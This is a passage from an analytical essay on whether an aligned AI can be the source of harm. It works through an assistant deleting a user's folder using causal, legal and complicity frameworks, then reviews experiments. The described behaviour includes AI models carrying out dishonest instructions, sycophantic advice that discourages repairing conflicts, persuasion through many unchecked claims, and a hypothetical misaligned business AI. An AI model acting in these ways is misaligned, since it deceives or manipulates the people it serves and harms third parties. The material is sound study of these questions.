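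On this approach, the AI can still be intent aligned with the developer, and it doesn't decide whose interests matter most. But the approach protects third parties only against harms that the developer thought to prohibit. If Mara's order is lawful and risks nothing worse than a tax penalty, this approach may do little for her partner. He might benefit indirectly, because OpenAI also wants assistants to choose methods that disrupt third parties as little as possible, and archiving the folder would save him the penalty.

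Anthropic gives outsiders somewhat more consideration. Claude takes instructions only from its principals, but it should also give weight to other people's interests. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. This seems workable in a negotiation, where the other side can look after itself, but the partner in variant (d) can't do that because they don't know that anything is happening.

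Another possibility is to count everyone affected as a principal. LaCroix includes people who are merely affected by a system among its possible principals, and holds that a system can perform well and be fully transparent but still be misaligned because it serves one group at another's expense. This would make the partner a principal, but Nyrup gives a good reason not to extend the term that far. He imagines a child who dies in a mine that supplies minerals for microchips, and who never used anything made from them. A central part of the injustice is that she had no place in the arrangement by which some people give tasks to machines, so calling her a party to it misses what was wrong.

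The same seems true of Mara's partner. He gave no instructions, so what the assistant owes him can't come from its role as an agent. It has to come from the ordinary duty not to injure people, which applies to everyone, including agents. The middle view then has two parts. The duty-based rule comes from what a faithful agent owes, and it covers harms that the principal didn't see coming. A separate standard, with a different source, covers harms that she knowingly imposes on others.

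The second part is harder to apply. If the partner has a legal right to the accounts, Mara's order may be unlawful, and the assistant can refuse it without any new theory. If the accounts are hers alone, his loss may be for the two of them to settle. An assistant that manages files often can't tell which is the case. It can tell Mara that her partner will have to pay, and suggest that she ask him first. It would be harder to justify telling him directly, since OpenAI, for one, rules out contacting a user's colleague uninvited, even to help resolve a difficulty between them.

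## How to tell whether the AI or the principal caused a harm

The source version is a claim about where harm comes from, so its defenders need a test for what counts as the source. The test can't mention alignment or competence, or the claim becomes true by definition. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have devised several tests of whether one event caused another, mostly for other disputes, so the tests are reasonably neutral. But they produce different results for Mara's folder, and some can't be applied until somebody decides what the assistant should have done instead.

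### The but-for test

English-speaking courts usually start by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant explicit test of "cause in fact" in criminal law and in tort, the law of civil wrongs. A driver who speeds past a house where a man is dying of a heart attack didn't cause the death, because the man would have died anyway.

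In variant (a), Mara confirmed the deletion after a warning. Suppose that if her assistant had refused, she would have deleted the folder herself with probability 0.9. A refusal would then have had a 0.1 chance of saving her accounts, and the assistant's action was a but-for cause of the loss only if a refusal would have saved them. The assistant's records won't show whether it would have. But defenders intend the source version to hold for every aligned and competent AI. If a million users gave orders like Mara's, about 100,000 of them would have kept their files after a refusal, and each of those cases is a counterexample to the source version.

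Mara's order is a but-for cause too, since the assistant wouldn't have touched the folder without it. A harm can have any number of but-for causes, and courts commonly hold each contributor fully liable when the harm wouldn't have happened without all of them. So a defender who says Mara caused the loss is right, but that doesn't show that the assistant didn't also cause it.

### Mara's script

Suppose Mara has also written a script that deletes old folders every midnight, and this folder is on its list. The assistant deletes the folder on her order at five in the afternoon, so the folder is already gone when the script runs. The assistant's action is not a but-for cause of the loss, because the script would have destroyed the accounts at midnight anyway. The script isn't a cause either, because it didn't delete them. By the but-for test, neither program caused the loss, although the assistant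 plainly deleted the accounts.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a well-known example with the same structure. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if she hadn't thrown. Most people still call Suzy's throw the cause.

To capture such judgements, Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, described situations by variables and by equations that show how each variable depends on the others. In Halpern's 2015 version of their definition, an event is an *actual cause* of a harm if:

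1. The event and the harm both happened.
2. There are some other facts (possibly none) such that, if we hold them as they actually were and change the event, the harm doesn't happen.
3. The event includes nothing superfluous. Dropping a lit cigarette may cause a fire, but dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing does not.

If we hold no other facts fixed, the second condition is just the but-for test. For Mara's folder, let A = 1 if the assistant deletes it at five, S = 1 if the script runs at midnight, D = 1 if the script finds the folder and deletes it, and L = 1 if the accounts are lost. Then:

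D = S ∧ ¬A

L = A ∨ D

In the actual case, A = 1, S = 1, D = 0 and L = 1. If we hold D at 0, since the script deleted nothing, and change A to 0, L becomes 0, so the assistant's deletion is an actual cause of the loss. The script is not an actual cause, because changing S to 0 leaves A at 1 and the accounts gone, whatever else we hold fixed. This agrees with the law, which usually imposes liability for the cause that took effect first and none for the cause it pre-empted.

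The method also works when we don't know what Mara would have done after a refusal. Like the script, she was ready to delete the folder herself but didn't. If we hold that fact fixed, the loss depends on the assistant in every case, not only in one out of ten. Her order is also an actual cause. So if "source" means actual cause, the source version is false whenever an AI carries out the damaging act, and variants (a) to (d) are all counterexamples.

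If the assistant and the script delete the folder at the same instant, the equation is L = A ∨ S, and the definitions disagree about the cause. Under the 2015 definition, the two deletions together are the cause and each is only part of it, while Halpern and Pearl's earlier definitions count each deletion as a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005) gives the example of two huntsmen who independently shoot the same person at the same moment. It seems clear that each huntsman should be held responsible, yet neither shot passes the but-for test.

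Some legal theorists deal with the huntsmen by using the NESS test, which asks whether an action was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the harm. Each shot passes this test, and so does each deletion. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the NESS test with the one based on equations.

Halpern can also count each as a full cause by adding variables that record how the harm came about, such as whether one deleter acted or both did. He regards this flexibility as a feature, but it gives a defender some room to choose a favourable model. In the midnight case, someone who leaves D out of the model, and so ignores which program reached the folder first, can demote the assistant from a cause to part of one. Halpern and Pearl say that their causal claims hold only relative to a particular model, so a fair test of the source version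 would have to fix the model before anyone knows whom it will favour.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

A defender might accept that the assistant was a cause but insist that Mara was more responsible. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned the earlier yes-or-no definition into a scale. If an action was a cause of some outcome, its degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

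where k is the smallest number of other facts we would have to change before the outcome depended on that action. If the action wasn't a cause, the degree is 0.

The main example is an election. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six voters could have changed the result alone, so k = 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one voter could change the result, so k = 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6.

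If there is no script and nobody else is ready to delete the folder, the assistant's deletion and Mara's order each have degree 1. These degrees aren't shares of a fixed total, just as the six winning voters don't have a sixth each, so we can't use them to assign, say, 90 per cent of the loss to Mara and 10 per cent to the assistant.

If the script deletes the folder at the same instant, the assistant's degree of responsibility falls to 1/2, because we would have to stop the script before the assistant's action made a difference. If the script was due to run at midnight, the assistant's degree is 1 if we may hold fixed the fact that the script deleted nothing. That requires imagining that the assistant held back, the script ran, and the folder somehow survived. Chockler and Halpern consider ruling out such strange situations in the case of Suzy and Billy, which would lower both Suzy's degree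 and the assistant's from 1 to 1/2.

Under this scale, a developer could also make each AI look less responsible by having more of them do the damage. If ten copies of an assistant simultaneously deleted a folder that any one of them could have deleted, each would have a degree of responsibility of only 1/10.

Chockler and Halpern define *blame* separately, to allow for what an agent knew. Their degree of blame is the agent's expected degree of responsibility, averaged over the situations it considered possible before it acted:

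blame = Σ (probability of situation × degree of responsibility in it)

Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle holds live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 and the others have 0. If each thinks the ten rifles are equally likely to be the loaded one, each has blame 1/10.

If an assistant deletes Mara's folder without looking inside, its blame for the loss depends on what knowledge we attribute to it. If it believed that 2 per cent of such folders hold the only copy of something important, its blame is about 0.02. If we use what it would have known after searching for a few seconds, its blame is about 1. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same choice for a doctor who gives a patient a drug without checking the patient's blood pressure. They note that legal theorists have defended using what the agent knew, what it should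 have known, and even what it knew afterwards. The duty to warn settles the choice for Mara's assistant because it covers what an agent should know, but that standard comes from the law of agency, not from the blame formula.

The formula gives a stranger result in variant (a), where the assistant's degree of blame is 1 because it had checked the folder and knew exactly what the deletion would destroy. It had done everything a careful employee would do, yet an assistant that never looked could score far lower. Chockler and Halpern say that they deliberately left intentions and alternative actions out of their definitions, and that moral questions require both. Leaving out intentions keeps the measure independent of alignment, as the source version requires, but because the measure also ignores alternatives, the warning does not lower the assistant's score.

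### Measuring harm against a baseline

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, bring alternatives back in. They measure how much worse off a person is than she would have been if the agent had taken some default action. For a finite number of possible outcomes, their definition is

h = Σ P(y\*) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

Here y is the actual outcome, y\* is an outcome that might have followed from the default action, and U is how good each outcome is for the person. P(y\*) is the probability that y\* would have occurred, given everything that happened. The "max" means that only outcomes better than the actual one count toward the harm.

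"Counterfactual Harm" compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both have an 80 per cent survival rate, but doctors prefer the first. If the default is no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody, while Treatment 2 harms 10 per cent of patients, because half of those it kills would have recovered without it.

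If the assistant complies silently, Mara is certain to lose 20,000 euros. We already assumed that she would delete the folder herself with probability 0.9 if the assistant refused. We also assume that she would drop the idea with probability 0.7 if the assistant warned her, and that in variant (c) she would never have thought of deleting the folder if the assistant hadn't proposed it.

| What the assistant did | Default action | Chance that the accounts would have survived | Expected loss it added |
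|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted the folder silently (b) | Refuse | 0.1 | 2,000 euros |
| Deleted the folder silently (b) | Warn, then obey | 0.7 | 14,000 euros |
| Proposed the deletion (c) | Propose nothing | 1 | 20,000 euros |
| Warned her and then obeyed (a) | Warn, then obey | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows describe the same folder deletion. The harm is seven times larger in the second row only because we compared the deletion with something else the assistant could have done.

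A refusal can itself be harmful by this measure. Mara loses 18,000 euros on average if the assistant refuses without explaining why, and 6,000 if it warns her and then obeys. The harm of refusing, measured against warning, is therefore at least 12,000 euros. It could be as much as 14,000, depending on whether the few users in Mara's position who would give up after a refusal are also the ones who would have heeded a warning. An experiment could measure how often users give up after a refusal and how often they heed a warning, but not how the same user would have responded to both. This is why Richens and colleagues insist that harm of this kind depends on a causal model as well as on statistics.

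They also describe an assistant that causes harm while single-mindedly pursuing its user's gain. Alice invests 80 dollars and expects an average return of 100 dollars, with a standard deviation of 100. Her AI assistant may leave the investment alone, which is the default here, or multiply it by up to 20. To maximise her expected return, it multiplies by 20, which turns a loss of 100 dollars into a loss of 2,000. Magnified losses of this kind happen about 16 per cent of the time. If Alice really wants the highest average return, the assistant is aligned and competent, but it is still the source of harm in this sense when such losses occur.

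Whether the AI counts as causing harm therefore depends on the default. If the default is to carry out the principal's order, an assistant that carries it out has not departed from the default, so its harm is zero whatever happens to the principal. The claim that the AI is not the source of harm is then true of every obedient AI, but only because someone chose obedience as the standard. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) raises this problem for medicine. A doctor prescribes the usual drug and the patient has a very rare and severe allergic reaction. The doctor surely harmed the patient, if accidentally. But the obvious default is to prescribe the usual drug, so by the formula there was no harm.

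Beckers and colleagues use a default level of welfare instead of a default action. Roughly, an action harms someone if it is an actual cause of an outcome that is worse for her than both this default level and the outcome of some alternative. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, give the amount as

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

where u(o) is her welfare in the actual outcome, u(o′) is her welfare in the alternative outcome and d is the default. If several alternatives qualify, the harm is the largest of the results.

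Keeping the accounts counts as 0 and losing them as −20,000 euros. If the default is that Mara keeps her accounts, d = 0 and the assistant did 20,000 euros of harm in every variant, including (a), and even with her script waiting to run at midnight. If she is entitled to no protection from her own orders, d = −20,000 and the assistant did no harm. If she is entitled to the average result of a proper warning, d = −6,000 and the assistant did 14,000 euros of harm, as before.

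The paper gives no general rule for choosing the default d and allows for reasonable disagreement about it. In one of its examples, a diner doesn't tip his waiter. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, the default plausibly includes a tip, so the diner has harmed the waiter. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the diner has only failed to benefit the waiter. Whether Mara's assistant harmed her by keeping quiet similarly depends on what users of such assistants are entitled to expect.

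Whether an AI caused a harm also depends on which actions count as available to it. Suppose a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead and will hit it within 8 seconds. Its designers allow 10 seconds for the driver, Bob, to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence without alerting him, and he is injured. If the car could only hit the fence or have a worse crash, Beckers and colleagues say that it harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because the alternative was worse. Bob replies that he could have steered clear if the car had alerted him. If alerting him counts as an available action, and he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. The developer of Mara's assistant could try the same defence by building a product that can only obey or refuse, then saying that it had no option to warn her.

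The two research groups still disagree about how to define harm. Richens and colleagues object that Beckers and colleagues' definition sometimes classifies harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute outside simple models. Beckers and colleagues object that comparing each treatment only with no treatment ignores what the other treatment would have achieved. By their definition, Treatment 1 harms 16 per cent of patients, not zero, presumably because Treatment 2 would have cured four-fifths of the 20 per cent who die.

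The law helps somewhat in choosing a baseline for Mara's case. People are usually not liable for failing to prevent a harm, but the more recent entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists exceptions for those who have a special status, have undertaken a task or have created the danger. An assistant that has taken on the job of looking after Mara's files fits the second exception, which favours comparing its silence with a warning. In variant (c) it also fits the third, because it created the danger by proposing the deletion. A bare tool that promised only to execute commands fits these two exceptions less well.

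The formal tests leave the source version in these positions:

| What "source" means | Is the source version true? |
|---|---|
| But-for cause | False as a guarantee, because some principals would not have done the damage themselves |
| Actual cause, or any degree of responsibility above zero | False whenever the AI carries out the damaging act |
| Harm compared with obeying | True, but only because of the chosen default |
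| Harm compared with refusing | False, by 2,000 euros in Mara's case |
| Harm compared with warning | True for orders like Mara's only if competence includes giving the warning |
| Harm compared with a default level of welfare | Undetermined until someone sets the level |

### When a later choice breaks the chain

A defender may reply that these tests treat a person's decision like any other physical event. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that ordinary people and courts treat decisions differently. If I leave a ladder outside and a burglar uses it to rob my neighbour, my carelessness was a but-for cause of the robbery, but we say the burglar caused it. On their view, a later, voluntary act intended to bring about the harm breaks the causal chain between that harm and earlier acts.

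Honoré defended the idea in his 2005 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Without some such limit, a student's success in an exam would belong equally to her parents, teachers, doctor and anyone else without whom she would have failed. He thought people would lose part of their sense of who they are if they had to share every success and failure so widely. He also reported that critics find the criteria too vague to decide hard cases, and doubt that a good way of explaining an event must also be a good way of deciding who should be held liable for it.

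English criminal law uses a version of the rule. In summarising its judgment in an appeal over the death of a man who had drunk whisky, the Court of Appeal (2026) restated that another person's act breaks the chain of causation only if it is "free, deliberate and informed". The prosecution argued that the man's decision to drink was not informed, because he didn't know something about another person. Mara's decision in variant (b) is similarly uninformed, since she didn't know what was in the folder.

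The rule does not excuse the assistant even in variant (a), which looks much better for the defender because Mara's confirmation was free, deliberate and informed. The rule excuses someone who acts *before* another person makes a free choice, but Mara chose before the assistant acted, and no human decision came between the deletion and the loss. Applied mechanically, the rule would sooner excuse Mara, because it would treat the assistant's later act as breaking the chain that began with her order.

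The assistant's role doesn't excuse Mara either. For an intervening act to break the causal chain, the more recent encyclopedia entry requires, among other conditions, that the person who intervenes be a responsible agent and not get the motive for the act from the first person. The assistant deleted the folder only because Mara asked it to, and modern law, as Honoré notes, holds only human beings and bodies such as companies and states legally responsible. The assistant's deletion therefore doesn't break the chain between Mara's order and the tax penalty.

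The doctrine is more useful to defenders when an AI only gives information. If Mara had asked how to delete a folder permanently, received instructions with a clear warning, and then deleted it herself, the last act would have been her own informed choice. But if the assistant had talked her into it, as in a version of (c) where she presses the button, her act may not break the causal chain, because her motive came from the assistant. As AI systems move from answering questions to carrying out tasks, fewer of their harms will have a human decision as the last step, so the doctrine will cover less of what they do.

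### Acting through another

A better legal basis for the source version is the old maxim *qui facit per alium facit per se* (whoever acts through another acts himself). If a landlord sends a man to change a tenant's locks, then for legal purposes the landlord has changed them, even though the other man did the work and acted last. By the same reasoning, Mara deleted her folder and the assistant was her means of doing it.

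This fits the structure of the case, but it supports only half of the defender's argument. The maxim makes Mara answerable for the deletion, but it doesn't show that the one who carried it out is not answerable. Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, and Honoré points out that the employee may or may not be liable as well. Under the Restatement of Agency, agents are liable to outsiders for their own wrongs, even when following orders. If the locksmith knew the eviction was unlawful, the tenant may be able to sue both men.

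When an intermediary is innocent, the person giving the orders bears all the responsibility. Someone who posts a poisoned cake is guilty of murder, but the postman who delivers it is not, because he doesn't know what is in the parcel. An assistant that deletes a folder is like the postman if it has no way of knowing what the folder holds. In variant (a), the assistant had read the contents and understood what their loss would mean, so the comparison is weaker, and it gets weaker as AI systems learn to foresee more of the effects of their actions. Anyone who uses the maxim to clear the AI completely has to treat the AI as a mere instrument, but the sufficiency claim describes an AI that tries to do what its principal wants and is good at it.

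### Helping with someone else's wrong

People who knowingly help a wrongdoer are usually accomplices, even if the plan was never theirs. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argued that people who intentionally take part in a wrong are accountable for what the others do, whether or not their own part made a difference. He discussed the bombing of Dresden, where each airman contributed almost nothing to the destruction. If we judged each airman only by what would have happened without him, nobody would be accountable for burning the city, because it would have burned anyway.

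The same objection applies if someone defends the assistant by saying that Mara would have deleted the folder by hand. Kutz's account relies on the intention to participate, and an intent-aligned AI comes close to having that intention by definition, since it is trying to do what its principal wants. If Mara wants her partner to pay the penalty in variant (d), alignment makes the assistant a participant in her plan. So on this account, alignment can make an AI more accountable for a principal's wrong. Whether software can have intentions in Kutz's sense is a separate question.

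Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), put more weight on causal contribution and less on shared aims. They argue that someone can be complicit by knowingly contributing to a wrong she deplores. Their example is aid workers in the camps that held refugees from Rwanda after the 1994 genocide, where food meant for civilians also sustained the killers who controlled the camps. On their account, how much blame a helper deserves depends on how bad the wrong is, how much she contributes, how freely and knowingly she acts, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Sometimes helping is still the right thing to do overall.

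On their account, the assistant is to blame in (d) because its deletion contributed to the harm and it knew the partner would pay, whether or not it shared Mara's aim. It would be less to blame if the penalty were 20 euros, or if it had reason to think the partner had agreed.

The harm in variant (a) doesn't count against the assistant on either account. Complicity requires a wrong, and Mara wronged nobody by making an informed decision about her own files. This matches the result from her consent and is probably the strongest ground for saying that harms to willing principals don't count against an AI.

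A defender could accept all this and reply that the AI is only an accomplice, and so not the *source* of the wrong, because an accomplice contributes through somebody else's action. The source version might then be true even if the AI deserved a good deal of blame. But the label doesn't fit Mara's assistant very well, because the assistant carried out the deletion itself. An accomplice normally lends the ladder while someone else commits the burglary, and nobody would describe a hired burglar as merely helping the person who hired him. To make the assistant an accomplice, the defender has to attribute its act to Mara through the maxim, which again means treating it as her instrument.

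### Bob and the business AI

These arguments all assume that we can tell the principal's contribution from the AI's. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, describes a case where doing so does little to settle who caused the harm. Bob is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy, which will determine whether his business thrives or struggles. He suspects that if everyone buys such systems, the systems will control everything within several hundred years. He buys one anyway, much as businesses keep using petrol vehicles while expecting climate change to be a catastrophe. The systems' actual goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name, and they eventually spend all the resources in the universe on many thriving 21st-century firms.

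This future satisfies the AI's strange values, which suggests misalignment. But it happened only because people like Bob knowingly preferred it to a long and glorious human future in which their businesses did less well, which suggests misuse. Grace adds that it may also have been an accident by the technology's makers, or by the legislators who left the decision to Bob. She concludes that the outcome needed both Bob's values and the AI's, and that tracing an outcome to one party's values doesn't necessarily make sense.

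The causal tests support her view. If each contribution was necessary, each is a but-for cause and an actual cause, with degree of responsibility 1. Halpern's example is a forest fire that starts only if an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes, both together. With many buyers, any one Bob may make no difference, and his degree of responsibility shrinks, as a voter's does in a landslide. Kutz would probably reply that making little difference doesn't excuse him, though it is less clear that buyers who never acted together took part in a joint act.

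Bob's AI is misaligned, but if it were aligned with him, his story would be a counterexample to the source version, at least for anyone who takes "source" to mean an actual cause. Grace describes the general danger as AI that gives people what they want at the expense of future or distant resources that they don't care about or don't own. An AI with no strange values of its own could do this for Bob if he cares about his business and not about the year 2500. It would serve him faithfully and well, and the rest of the world would still lose its future. Asking whose values caused the damage wouldn't help divide the blame, because Bob and his AI would be pursuing the same ones.

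## How far AI systems shape what their principals ask for

Bob wanted his business to thrive before he bought an AI system to plan for it. The source version assumes that principals generally have wants like this, which the AI serves but did not create. If AI systems also change what people want, or what they are willing to ask for, then an AI may have partly caused the order it receives, which makes the order a weaker excuse for carrying it out.

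### Dai's worry about well-meaning AIs

In the debate that followed Christiano's post on alignment, Wei Dai argued that AIs could corrupt human values without meaning to. He started from a known weakness of machine learning, which is that a system that labels photographs accurately may still mislabel ones that someone has slightly altered to fool it (adversarial examples) or ones unlike those it learned from. Dai saw no reason to think human values are less prone to such failures. He suspected that people behave sensibly only in a small and hard-to-define range of situations, and that helpful AIs could take them outside it.

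An AI might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up. It might offer them things that appeal irresistibly to some of their desires, such as more addictive versions of today's games and social media. Or it might produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, perhaps because someone had sincerely asked for its help.

Even a search for what people find most appealing can go wrong in this way. Suppose Mara asks her assistant how much she owes her business partner. It drafts 500 arguments and shows her the one it expects her to find most convincing. If five of them contain a flaw that she can't see and that makes them unusually convincing, she will read one of those five, even though they make up only 1 per cent of the arguments. The assistant could look for the soundest argument instead, but there is no agreed way to check whether a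 moral argument is sound.

One alignment researcher thought Dai's comparison was weaker than it seemed, because people can also reason explicitly, and explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike those humans evolved in. Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other. But both can also be wrong in the same direction, and he doubted that the check would withstand a powerful optimiser, since cults had already got past it.

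Someone else asked how a person's values could be wrong at all. A system that labels a cat as a dog is wrong about the cat, but it is less clear what Mara's values could be wrong about. Christiano answered that society's values change over time and that we have preferences about how they change. Dai objected that this assumes there is no fact about what we ought to value. If there is such a fact, far more could be at stake than our preferences about how our values develop.

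Christiano agreed that the problem was real but guessed that work on it would be about ten times less cost-effective than work on alignment. He thought that changes in work, schooling, family ties and religion over the last few centuries may have altered people's values in unwelcome ways more than AI will. He also expected an aligned AI to try to limit the disruption, though imperfectly. It could compete with other people and their AIs on its principal's behalf while she took as long as she liked to reflect. He thought a bigger obstacle was that most people don't care how their values change. Dai considered well-motivated AI that corrupts values as dangerous as badly motivated AI. He pointed out that about 20 researchers worked full time on motivation and none, as far as he knew, on corrupted values.

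Christiano's reply is about priorities, so it could be right without supporting the claim that intent alignment ensures the AI is not the source of harm. If an aligned AI changes its principal's values even slightly, some of her later orders will depend on that change. The claim therefore holds only if such changes come from AIs that are misaligned or incompetent. Persuasive but wrong arguments may be failures of competence. Changes caused by sudden power are harder to attribute to misalignment or incompetence, because an AI gives people power simply by doing what they ask.

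### Instructions and compliance

Dai offered an argument rather than data, but researchers have since run experiments on parts of the question. To read them, it helps to separate two ways in which an AI's design, *d*, can affect how often users cause harm through it:

H(*d*) = q(*d*) × c(*d*)

Here q is the share of users who give a harmful instruction, c is the share of those instructions that the AI carries out, and H is the share of users whose harmful instruction takes effect. If 50 out of 1,000 users give a harmful instruction and the AI obeys 90 per cent of them, 45 harmful instructions take effect. If a redesign led 100 users to give one, that number would double to 90, even though the AI would be no more obedient. The source version can allow for changes in c, but it has a problem if the design of an aligned, competent AI raises q.

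### Cheating through a machine

Nils Köbis and colleagues measured both quantities in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, published in *Nature* in 2025. Most of the evidence came from a game in which participants saw the result of a die roll and reported it. Higher reports earned more money, so participants could gain by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine report for them. Honesty depended heavily on how participants gave the machine its instructions, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

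| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They told the machine which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| They trained the machine on data from an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest player | About half |
| They set a seven-point scale between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

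These results show that a system's design can change what people tell it to do. All the participants had the same reason to cheat, but far more of them got the machine to cheat when they could do it by setting a goal. Between a third and a half of those who used the scale to cheat did so as much as possible.

The formats offered slightly different choices. Someone who tells a machine to report a six whenever it sees a one has spelled out a lie, whereas someone who moves a scale two points towards profit has left the details to the machine. Lying was the only way to raise the profit in this game, so the second person also asked for dishonesty, but may have found it easier not to think of it that way. People's requests can also change without any shift in their values. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), a theoretical paper that discusses these experiments, models AI that alters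 people's behaviour by changing which actions are open to them, while their preferences stay fixed throughout each interaction.

Much of the effect seems to come from the choice of interface. Honesty fell by about 20 percentage points when people handed the task to a machine that did exactly what they specified, and by roughly another 60 when they only had to set a goal. A developer could avoid much of the second drop by making users state what they want done. The first drop is harder to avoid, because it occurred with the most explicit instructions the researchers tried.

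Other studies in the series measured compliance. Participants wrote instructions in their own words for a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, and for a human agent, who could earn a bonus by acting as the writer intended. Both carried out nearly all the honest instructions. GPT-4 complied with fully dishonest instructions 93 per cent of the time in the die game, compared with 42 per cent for the human agents. In a second game, about reporting income for tax, the figures were 61 and 26 per cent.

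This gap is a difference in execution. Given the same 100 fully dishonest instructions in the die game, the machine would have carried out about 51 more than human agents would. Several other models from the same period behaved similarly, but all of these models are now old, and current ones may comply at different rates. The researchers also found some evidence, though weaker than the evidence on compliance, that people intended more dishonesty when instructing an AI than when instructing a human. That is a difference in q, and it would make sense if people expect machines not to object.

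The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on cheating in that particular task, written in the user's own instructions, but a user who wants to cheat has little reason to add one.

### Advice and flattery

An AI system that carries out a person's instructions may also advise that person before receiving them. *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021) reports an earlier experiment with the same kind of die game, in which some participants received AI-written advice and others received none. Honest reporting would average 3.5, but participants without advice reported an average of 4.22. Advice to be honest left the average at 4.22. Advice to be dishonest raised it to 4.99, roughly doubling the average overstatement from 0.72 to 1.49.

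The participants then reported their own rolls, so the advice changed what they did rather than what they told a machine to do. The result is still relevant here, because a person who has accepted an argument for lying could then tell a machine to lie. The paper suggests that people can also shift some of the moral blame for their dishonesty onto an AI adviser. A defender of the source version would want to put that blame back on the person.

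If a principal never wanted to lie, an assistant that recommends lying isn't serving her, so this kind of influence seems avoidable. Flattery is a harder case because people like it. AI researchers call an assistant *sycophantic* if it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared sycophantic and non-sycophantic models that advised people on a conflict with someone else. After the sycophantic advice, participants were significantly less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. They also trusted the model more, rated its answers more highly and were more likely to say they would use it again.

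In an exploratory analysis of the advice, the sycophantic model was significantly less likely to mention the other person or bring up that person's point of view. These omissions may explain part of the effect, but the analysis doesn't establish the cause.

Of the experiments on advice, this one comes closest to showing that an AI's conduct can change a user's instructions, because the two models treated users differently and the users left with different intentions. Someone who no longer wants to apologise presumably won't ask for help with an apology, and may ask for help with an angry letter instead, but the experiment stopped before recording any instructions. People also don't always do what they say they intend to.

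### Persuasion on someone else's behalf

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how much AI can change people's minds when instructed to. They ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

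The AI moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did. It also beat 56 elite debaters by 4.6 points, even though four of them were world champions and the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours each on paid research. Coaching with the same AI did not significantly improve the debaters' results. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

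The AI seems to have outperformed the debaters by saying more. Its messages were several times longer than theirs, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people mostly could not tell them apart.

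Most of the AI's effect on opinions wore off, shrinking from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. By then, the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. But even a brief change of mind can be enough if the person gives an assistant an order during that time and the assistant acts on it at once.

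In the experiments, the AI persuaded people who were not its principals. Its principals were the researchers, and it did what they wanted, so the experiments show no change in either instructions or execution. The results do show how vulnerable a principal might be to *other people's* AIs. If a rival company's AI talked Mara into ordering something foolish, her own assistant could carry out the order faithfully, and the source of the loss would arguably be neither Mara nor her assistant. Dai expected such contests to favour the attacker. It is easy to measure whether someone has accepted an idea, so AIs can learn to persuade, whereas a defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information.

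It is less clear whether an assistant sways its own principal by accident. A conscientious assistant might also give a long answer with many facts to an ordinary question. If the number of claims persuades people regardless of why the AI makes them, thorough answers could steer Mara even though the assistant had no view about what she should do. Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI to persuade, so their results don't settle this.

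### What happens in ordinary use

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and two other institutions, studied people using an assistant for their own purposes. They used an automated, privacy-preserving method to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. They called this *disempowerment potential* because they could seldom tell a user's values from a transcript.

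Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, but that would still be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any type occurred in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

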